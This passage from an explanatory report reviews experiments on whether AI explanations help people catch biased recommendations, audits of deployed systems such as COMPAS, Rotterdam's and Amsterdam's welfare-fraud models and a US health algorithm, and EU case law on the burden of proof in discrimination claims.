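Newer models have replaced most of those tested in the studies of stated reasons, including Claude Sonnet 4 (the model in the loan example), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3. Published tests of whether stated reasons hide discrimination do not yet seem to cover models released in the second half of 2026. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model performs similarly to its predecessors on prompts about bias, but a model could do well on such prompts and still leave an applicant's religion out of its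 reasons for a refusal.

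## Experiments and surveys with people who see explanations

A loan officer who sees the model's score and its reasons could, in principle, catch a biased refusal before it reaches the applicant. Human review is also common in hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without it. Review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer notices the bias and acts on it, and experiments show that people can notice bias without acting on it.

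### Noticing unfairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American crowdworkers to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from a simple model that the researchers had trained on COMPAS data, with race as an input. Each participant read about six defendants, saw a prediction and an explanation for each, and rated the fairness of the prediction process from 1 to 7. A participant saw only one of four styles of explanation:

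- influence: plus and minus signs showing how heavily the model weighs each feature
- demographic: for each feature, the percentage of similar people in the training data who had the predicted outcome
- sensitivity: the changes that would reverse the prediction, such as a different race (a counterfactual explanation)
- case-based: the percentage of past defendants with identical features who had the predicted outcome

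Some participants saw a second version of the model, trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. On average, people rated this version as fairer. They also gave lower fairness ratings to predictions that a change of race would have reversed. Sensitivity explanations exposed those cases significantly better than influence explanations did, which is unsurprising because they show directly that race made the difference.

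This worked only on people who already objected to the use of race. About a third of the participants considered it fair or neutral to use race to predict crime, and they rated the original model no lower than the adjusted one, even though the explanation showed them how race had affected the predictions. People who trusted machine learning in general rated predictions as even fairer after seeing an influence or demographic explanation, both of which describe the whole model.

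The experiment also made the bias unusually easy to find. Race decided the prediction in two of the six cases each participant saw, but in only 23 of about 1,000 cases in the test data, so someone reviewing ordinary cases would see roughly one in 40. The screen also showed race, whereas the lender's loan officer sees only a postcode.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when people see a proxy for gender rather than gender itself. They took real loan records from the lending site Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented gender so that women repaid on time less often. One model used gender as an input. Another instead used the borrower's college, which was a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges.

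The 350 participants, also American crowdworkers, each judged whether ten applicants would repay on time. They saw the model's prediction for each applicant, and some also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to it. The model always predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. After this round, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants using the college model also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

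The table gives the main effects. The fairness rating runs from 1 to 5, the last column is in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Model uses | What changed | Fairness rating | Women judged likely to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Charts added | −0.89* | −13* |
| College | Charts added | +0.11 | −7* |
| Gender | Bias disclosed to people with charts | −0.01 | +8* |
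| College | Bias disclosed to people with charts | −0.43* | +7* |
| College | Bias and link to gender disclosed to people with charts | −0.66* | +10* |

The charts helped people notice when the model used gender directly, but not when it used a proxy for gender. Some participants took the model's negative weight on women's colleges as a fact about the colleges. One justified a negative prediction by writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". A loan officer could easily take a negative weight on South as a fact about the neighbourhood.

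More worryingly, participants who saw charts judged fewer women likely to repay, whichever model they used, while their judgments of men didn't change significantly. With charts, people using the gender model were therefore more aware of its bias but also followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. The charts also raised participants' accuracy, but this is little reason to favour them, because the researchers had built the data so that a prejudice against women would often be correct.

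Decisions became fairer after disclosure, which gave participants the group-level information missing from the charts. But people who had both charts and disclosure did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither, so disclosure seems mostly to have undone the harm from the charts. Nobody judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, and everyone had just answered questions about fairness, so practice or the questions could account for part of the improvement.

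The disclosure did not sway some participants, one of whom wrote afterward that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants' decisions were still consistently fairer than the model's own, with or without charts, but the charts made the improvement smaller.

### Following biased advice

Wilson and colleagues tested how strongly biased advice can sway people who would otherwise choose evenly. They asked 528 people to pick candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the work histories for quality and signalled race through names and memberships in groups such as a Black student union. All the candidates were men.

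Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice favoured neither group. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. They followed the advice closely whichever group it favoured, and whether the bias was total or set at the milder level the researchers had measured in real language models. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were still influenced by them.

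Because the résumés were matched, the effect is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary hiring round. When candidates are equally good, following a recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between them, and a participant who sees only a few rounds may not notice that the recommendations always favour the same group. If the candidate from the disfavoured group were stronger, the reviewer would at least have a reason to disagree.

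Taking an implicit association test beforehand did help. The test measures how quickly people link a race with high or low status, and participants who took it were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. It may have worked by making people think about their own associations, or simply by revealing what the study was about.

Wilson and colleagues didn't vary whether people saw explanations. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre showed explanations to professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for the researchers.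 Those in the hiring version had added up numbers for five minutes, and those in the lending version had received money and decided how much to give back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants could see this in the grades shown for each characteristic. For example, a man might have two pluses next to his gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers also warned them that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate.

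Participants advised by the generic model followed its recommendations as often as others followed the fair model's. Human oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, because Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality and could override the model. In its summary of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

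Everyone who had AI advice also had an explanation, and everyone who used the generic model also saw the warning, so the experiment can't show whether either one made things better or worse. It does show that openly displaying the role of gender to experienced people, with a warning attached, was not enough.

The best direct evidence on biased advice with and without explanations comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients unaided, three with help from a standard model and three with help from a model that the researchers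 had made systematically wrong. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the models' predictions.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
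| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations might have lowered accuracy slightly or might have restored more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. They clearly didn't restore all of it, even though some of them should have made the bias obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

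This study uses "bias" to mean a systematic error, and it measured accuracy, not a gap between groups. It provides strong evidence that experts follow a faulty model even when an explanation shows the fault, but only indirect evidence about discrimination.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) measured the gap between groups directly. Their 600 lay participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Eight of the recommendations were right. The other six were wrong in the stereotypical direction, labelling three women who were professors as teachers and three men who were teachers as professors.

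Every participant got the same 14 recommendations, and only the explanations differed. One group saw no explanations, and a second saw highlighted words from a model that used only job-related vocabulary, such as "research" or "students". A third saw highlights from a model that used only words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband".

Explanations did not make people more accurate. Average accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related highlights and 58% with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%.

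The explanations changed who was affected by the errors. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of women professors for teachers, but only 22% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to about 10 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. Many of the extra overrides relabelled women as professors and men as teachers, regardless of their actual jobs. The gap shrank because participants shifted errors from one group to the other, not because they got better at spotting them. Some of the shifts behind this result were only marginally significant, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

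The highlighted words also affected how fair people thought the AI was. For identical recommendations, they rated its fairness 3.5 out of 5 on average when they saw job-related words and 2.5 when they saw gendered ones. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest, but they were no better at choosing which ones to override. A developer with two models that make the same decisions could therefore avoid scrutiny by deploying the one whose explanations look more respectable. This is similar to fairwashing but milder, and it doesn't require the developer to falsify anything.

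### Why the results differ

Explanations that revealed the use of gender led Schoeffer's participants to resist the bias and Goyal's to go along with it. The most likely reason is that Goyal's explanations gave participants other reasons to follow the model. Schoeffer's gendered model used only gendered words, so anyone who dismissed those words had no reason left to follow it. Goyal's charts showed gender alongside loan size, the borrower's job and other ordinary factors, so a participant could set gender aside and still find grounds for a refusal. One participant did this, writing that the other negatives still pointed to late payment. Real credit models have many inputs, so they are closer to Goyal's case.

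The tasks differed as well. Readers can weigh the evidence in a biography about a person's job, but few people can tell from a loan application whether a stranger will repay, so they depend more on the model. Money may also have mattered in the European experiment. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicants performed well, so anyone who believed gender predicted performance had a reason to follow the generic model despite the warning.

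The wider research on explanations is similarly split. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes one set of studies in which explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI, and many others in which they made people worse at knowing when to rely on it. Some of the good results may come from blind trust, because an explanation that persuades people to follow an accurate model will raise their accuracy even if they understand nothing. Explanations may also add little when the AI's advice is accurate. In one experiment covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

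*In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps when it lets a person check whether the AI's answer is right. That fits most of these results. A heat map can show that a model focused on a patient's bones, but the clinician still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia. An explanation that names income would prompt a loan officer to check an applicant's stated income against a payslip, but she can't check for bias against group B from a single application.

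The evidence gives little reason to expect experts to do better than crowdworkers. The clinicians in Jabbour's study and the professionals in Gaudeul's were susceptible to biased advice, and Wilson and colleagues found that previous hiring experience made no difference to people's choices.

The artificial settings are a bigger limitation. Nobody in these experiments lost a job or a home, and the largest rewards were a few euros. Exposure was also short, at about 18 minutes for Dodge's participants and 12 for Schoeffer's. A loan officer who sees thousands of explanations might eventually notice that South always counts against people, particularly if she knows the town. She might also stop reading the explanations, or start judging people the same way. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even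 after they no longer had access to the model. If biased explanations can still affect decisions after a single session, longer exposure won't necessarily help.

### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI decisions to be interpretable across a wide range of uses, and considered this more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

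Two citizens' juries in the UK compared AI systems that were more accurate with systems that were easier to explain (van der Veer et al., 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). Each jury had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing evidence and deliberating. The jurors preferred accuracy in two healthcare scenarios. In the other two, about recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more.

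High stakes alone can't explain the jurors' answers, then, because a criminal justice decision can matter as much to someone as a medical one. Their reasons suggest that it also matters whether people can act on an explanation. They thought explanations would help people learn how to improve their prospects, and a rejected job applicant can use that help more easily than a patient waiting for a diagnosis. They also thought explanations would help humans find and correct bias, but the experiments above put that in doubt, at least where the bias works through a proxy. If the jurors had seen Goyal's results, they might have asked for approval rates by group as well.

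Both studies also asked people to accept a trade-off that may be small or absent in practice, as the comparisons of models on health data suggest.

People can also like an explanation without benefiting from it. In another study covered by the medical imaging review, which was only a survey, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as highly understandable and trustworthy. In a third, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual explanations to two other types for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings don't show that the explanations would help anyone reject bad advice, and Schoeffer's results suggest that an explanation people are comfortable with can make them less likely to reject it.

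In interviews and workshops after the European experiment, the professionals who took part asked for better guidance on when to override an AI recommendation. They also said they put their company's interests first when these conflict with their own view of fairness.

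## Audits of systems in use

In most of these experiments, the researchers built in the bias themselves, but auditors have examined systems that officials and doctors were already using to help decide whom to detain, treat or investigate. The auditors' access ranged from public records to a complete copy of the model, and it largely determined what they could find.

### Public records: COMPAS

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, tested COMPAS without seeing its formula. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they requested two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. They matched the scores to public criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches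 were wrong.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher-risk. The results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher-risk | 59% | 35% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders labelled low-risk | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that were correct | 63% | 59% |

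ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled higher-risk. *Response to ProPublica*, from the developer equivant (formerly Northpointe), objects that these error rates ignore the difference in the two groups' base rates of reoffending. It defends COMPAS as having predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label is about equally likely to be correct in both groups. ProPublica's own figures of 63% and 59% roughly support this, and Chouldechova's equation explains why COMPAS couldn't also have had equal error rates.

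Because the records were public, the two sides could at least argue over the same data. For example, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends including in one analysis people with less than two years of follow-up.

The highest scores also overstated women's risk relative to men's, a problem that predictive parity between races doesn't address. Among people who scored 8 to 10, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it, so the problem came partly from the deployer's choice.

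Public records were much less useful for finding causes. After adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher score. Some of that difference might come from inputs missing from the public records. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

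The number of inputs to the COMPAS risk score is disputed. Rudin and others describe COMPAS as using more than 130 factors. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study, equivant rejects that count, saying that most of the 137 items assess people's needs and play no part in the risk score. If equivant is right, Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with three short rules exaggerates how complicated COMPAS is.

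*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) lists people who had serious criminal records but low COMPAS scores for violence. Their data may have been entered wrongly, or the formula may give those records little weight. If the formula were public, anyone could find out by recalculating the scores. Defendants have the same difficulty checking their own scores, an issue that reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in the Loomis case.

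*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) says that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". That seems unfair as a criticism of the error rates, which anyone can recalculate from the published counts, but reasonable as a criticism of the claim that the formula itself was biased. Publishing the formula would have helped to test that claim.

### Outside testing: facial analysis

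In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. They had no access to the models or the training data, but they could submit pictures and see the answers. Unlike ProPublica, they knew the right answers without waiting two years, because they chose the pictures.

Two existing collections of test pictures were unsuitable for comparing error rates across skin types, since about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. A system can perform badly on a small group in such a collection and still have a low overall error rate. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of the pictures, an error rate of 35% among them would add less than two percentage points to the overall rate. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a collection balanced by gender and skin type. Among the systems tested, the highest error rate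 was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The lack of darker-skinned faces in the older collections suggests that developers may have caused the problem by training their systems on similar pictures. Outside testing couldn't confirm this, but the companies could fix the problem without outsiders knowing the cause.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) measured how error rates changed after the first audit named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Within seven months, all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. These misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

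This contrast suggests that naming the companies helped cause their improvement, which was not just general progress in the industry. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round. The named companies also knew which set of faces the auditors had used, so their systems may have improved more on those faces than on others.

### Internal data: a health programme

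Hospitals in the US use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Algorithms of this type are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using data from a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores for 49,618 patients, along with those patients' later costs and health records. They also knew which outcome the developer had trained the algorithm to predict.

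Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, even though race was not an input.

The cause was the label, which is the outcome a developer trains a model to predict. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the developer had used medical costs as a stand-in for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including obstacles that poorer patients face in getting care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Any model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how much care Black patients need.

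An auditor who tested the algorithm only on costs would probably have passed it. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A feature attribution would have been little help either, because the label isn't one of the inputs. It could describe the model accurately without showing that the model was predicting the wrong thing.

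Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how a correction would change who qualified automatically. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict, so a correction used in practice may well achieve less. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted costs and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

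The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished their analysis. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Training the algorithm on a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review had corrected very little of the bias. Doctors made the final choice for many patients, and 19.2% of the people who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from each score level would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%. This is consistent with the experiments in which experts mostly followed biased advice, although administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

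### The model itself: Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking benefit rules. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Each year, the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores, sometimes by searching their homes. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists, working with the magazine WIRED, examined how the model worked.

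Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the source code and a list of inputs, and later, when it faced possible court action, the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the city accidentally included real records, without names, in the file containing the charts.

The model had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, so the journalists could have learned very little by reading it, but they could run it on any data they liked. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one copy and to a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They did the same for other inputs and compared the real scores of each group.

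The two methods gave different results, and the real scores alone could not have separated the effects of sex and parenthood from those of related inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's real scores were 0.01 higher than men's on average, but changing only a person's sex made a difference of almost 0.02, so other inputs were partly hiding the effect of sex. Parents were over-represented among high-risk people by a factor of almost 1.7, but when everyone was treated as the parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference for parents therefore came from related inputs, such as past relationships.

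When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to "poor" in the model's inputs, it flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they set everyone's to "good". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Combinations of inputs had an even larger effect. The profile of a migrant mother was over five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

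The training data also underrepresented young people. Age was the most important input, and the model gave younger people higher risk scores based on data that included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

Lighthouse Reports had Rotterdam's model but couldn't calculate how often it was wrong about each group, because the city withheld the records of who had broken the rules. The journalists could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but not whether women with high scores were less likely than men with high scores to have broken the rules. ProPublica could make that sort of comparison for COMPAS without access to its formula, because it had outcomes from public records.

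The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. Another internal document indicates that random checks find a problem in about 21% of cases, which would put the model's success rate at about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but on these figures about two in three investigations would still have found nothing.

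Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and confirmed that it had not used the code it had written to check whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city had already paused the model in 2021, although Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) suggests that the journalists ended the system's use. According to an earlier story carried by the Pulitzer Center, government-backed auditors had criticised the model because some of its data could produce biased results and because citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them.

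### Open from the start: Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the national childcare benefits scandal came to light. The model was supposed to pick out applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers were doing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups more equally.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that did well in the heart study. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

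A council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected to the experiment. The city dropped some inputs in response, but the council still wanted the experiment stopped. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

When Lighthouse Reports asked for documents in 2023, the city complied immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports published the results in June 2025. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier figures, but the tests gave outsiders the error rates they had lacked in Rotterdam.

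The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants, while every other measure was worse for non-Dutch applicants. This is the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. The figures imply that investigators considered 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Those judgments might themselves be biased, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective.

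Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that the groups would bear the same burden of needless investigations. In a test on past applications, the original model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city then retrained the model with different weights. Among applications that had needed investigation, the city gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't needed investigation. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap in how often flags were wrong and made the model's errors more unequal between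 parents and other applicants.

In 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the retrained model. The bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than they were at choosing whom to investigate, although internal tests had suggested a 20% improvement in accuracy. The city ended the project that November, having spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 paid to Deloitte.

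People close to the project disagree about why it failed. Lighthouse Reports attributes some of the excess investigations to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the applications in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. The city could have corrected that by raising the cut-off, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction.

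Chance might explain part of the change. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, which is close to the earlier figures, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, or about 2% of the time if the model wrongly flagged 25% of applicants. These estimates give some support to the request by Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, for another 12 months of testing.

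Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks more testing would not have addressed his main objection, which was that a city shouldn't use data on past behaviour to judge people in this way at all. He had also argued beforehand that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to narrower groups, such as migrant women.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the Smart Check project, points out that ending it meant going back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, so the retrained model's errors in the pilot resembled their bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' process during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. Berkers's objection seems right, but it is a reason to fix the caseworkers' process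 and doesn't show that Smart Check would have been fairer.

Because the model was readable, outsiders could see which inputs it used and how they affected a score. But nobody seems to have predicted the reversal from that information, and it was revealed only by results broken down by group. The city deserves credit for releasing those results, especially since its formal disclosure is much less informative. The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, was last updated in September 2025. It lists the system as out of use, but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. It gives no results from the pilot.

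### Which systems get audited

These audits can't show how common bias is, because the systems they examined are not a random sample. ProPublica chose a county in a state with strong disclosure laws. Buolamwini and Gebru could test only products that accepted their pictures. Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. Even Rotterdam released some of the most important data by mistake. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

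The selection of systems for audit could make deployed systems look better or worse than they are. An organisation that opens its system to outsiders may have taken more care than most, as Amsterdam did, so the hidden systems are probably worse. But journalists and researchers also look for systems they already suspect, and an audit that finds discrimination is likely to get more attention than one that doesn't. For example, ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS is far more famous than a study ProPublica mentions of 34,000 federal offenders, in which the researchers found higher average risk scores for Black offenders but concluded that bias was not the reason.

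Many systems have received hardly any independent scrutiny. In 2013, researchers reviewed 19 tools for predicting reoffending in the US and found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often done by the tools' developers. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its welfare model for bias. Laws that require audits could make the sample of audited systems less selective, depending on which organisations they cover and whether those organisations comply.

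Many systems escape scrutiny for reasons other than complexity. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a tool that more than 100 Dutch municipalities used for two decades to decide which benefit recipients to check. It consisted of a spreadsheet and a short program, and its inputs included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Anyone with basic training could have followed the tool's calculations, but journalists first had to obtain its files and reconstruct it.

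## Court rulings and regulators' cases

Courts often have less information than the journalists had in Rotterdam when they decide whether a system discriminates. When evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses. Secrecy therefore helps an organisation when its opponent has that burden and hurts it when the organisation has the burden itself.

### The burden of proof in European equality law

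The EU's equality directives divide a case into two steps, as *Les conséquences du renversement de la charge de la preuve* explains. The claimant has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. If she succeeds, the other side has to prove that it didn't discriminate.

Claimants can find it hard to show a disadvantage because the other side usually has the records. In a paper on EU anti-discrimination law, Beale imagines a train company that requires all drivers to work flexible shifts around the clock. A woman who says this disadvantages women would normally need to show what proportion of the workforce can comply, but the company may never have collected that figure.

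The leading case on opacity, Danfoss, dates from 1989 and involved no algorithm. The Danish company Danfoss paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade and added individual supplements. ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991) notes that only the employer knew the criteria. Women in the disputed grades earned 6.85% less than men on average. A woman could see her total pay but not how much of it was for training or flexibility, so she couldn't tell where she had lost out.

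The European Court of Justice held that an employer must prove its pay practice isn't discriminatory if the pay system is totally lacking in transparency and the claimant shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. Otherwise, the court reasoned, women would have no effective way to enforce equal pay. Such an employer has to reveal how it applies its criteria in order to win.

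Suppose a court applied the same reasoning to the imaginary lender. If members of group B knew the two approval rates, 60% and 42%, the model's secrecy would count against the lender. But if the lender also hid the approval rates, those members couldn't meet the second condition. Danfoss therefore has a serious weakness as a remedy for secrecy, because a lender that hid both its model and its approval rates would be safer than one that hid only its model.

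Meister (2012) shows how little a person can do about suspected discrimination without figures for whole groups. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving reasons. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked whether the company had hired someone else. In *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law gave her no right to that information, even if she plausibly claimed to meet the job's requirements. But an employer's refusal to give any access to information may be one of the factors that support a presumption of discrimination.

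Thompsons' *Selection for interview* lists other facts that the German court had to weigh, including the company's admission about the applicant's level of expertise. In 2013, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that these facts, even combined with the company's refusal, were not enough for a presumption of discrimination, and she lost.

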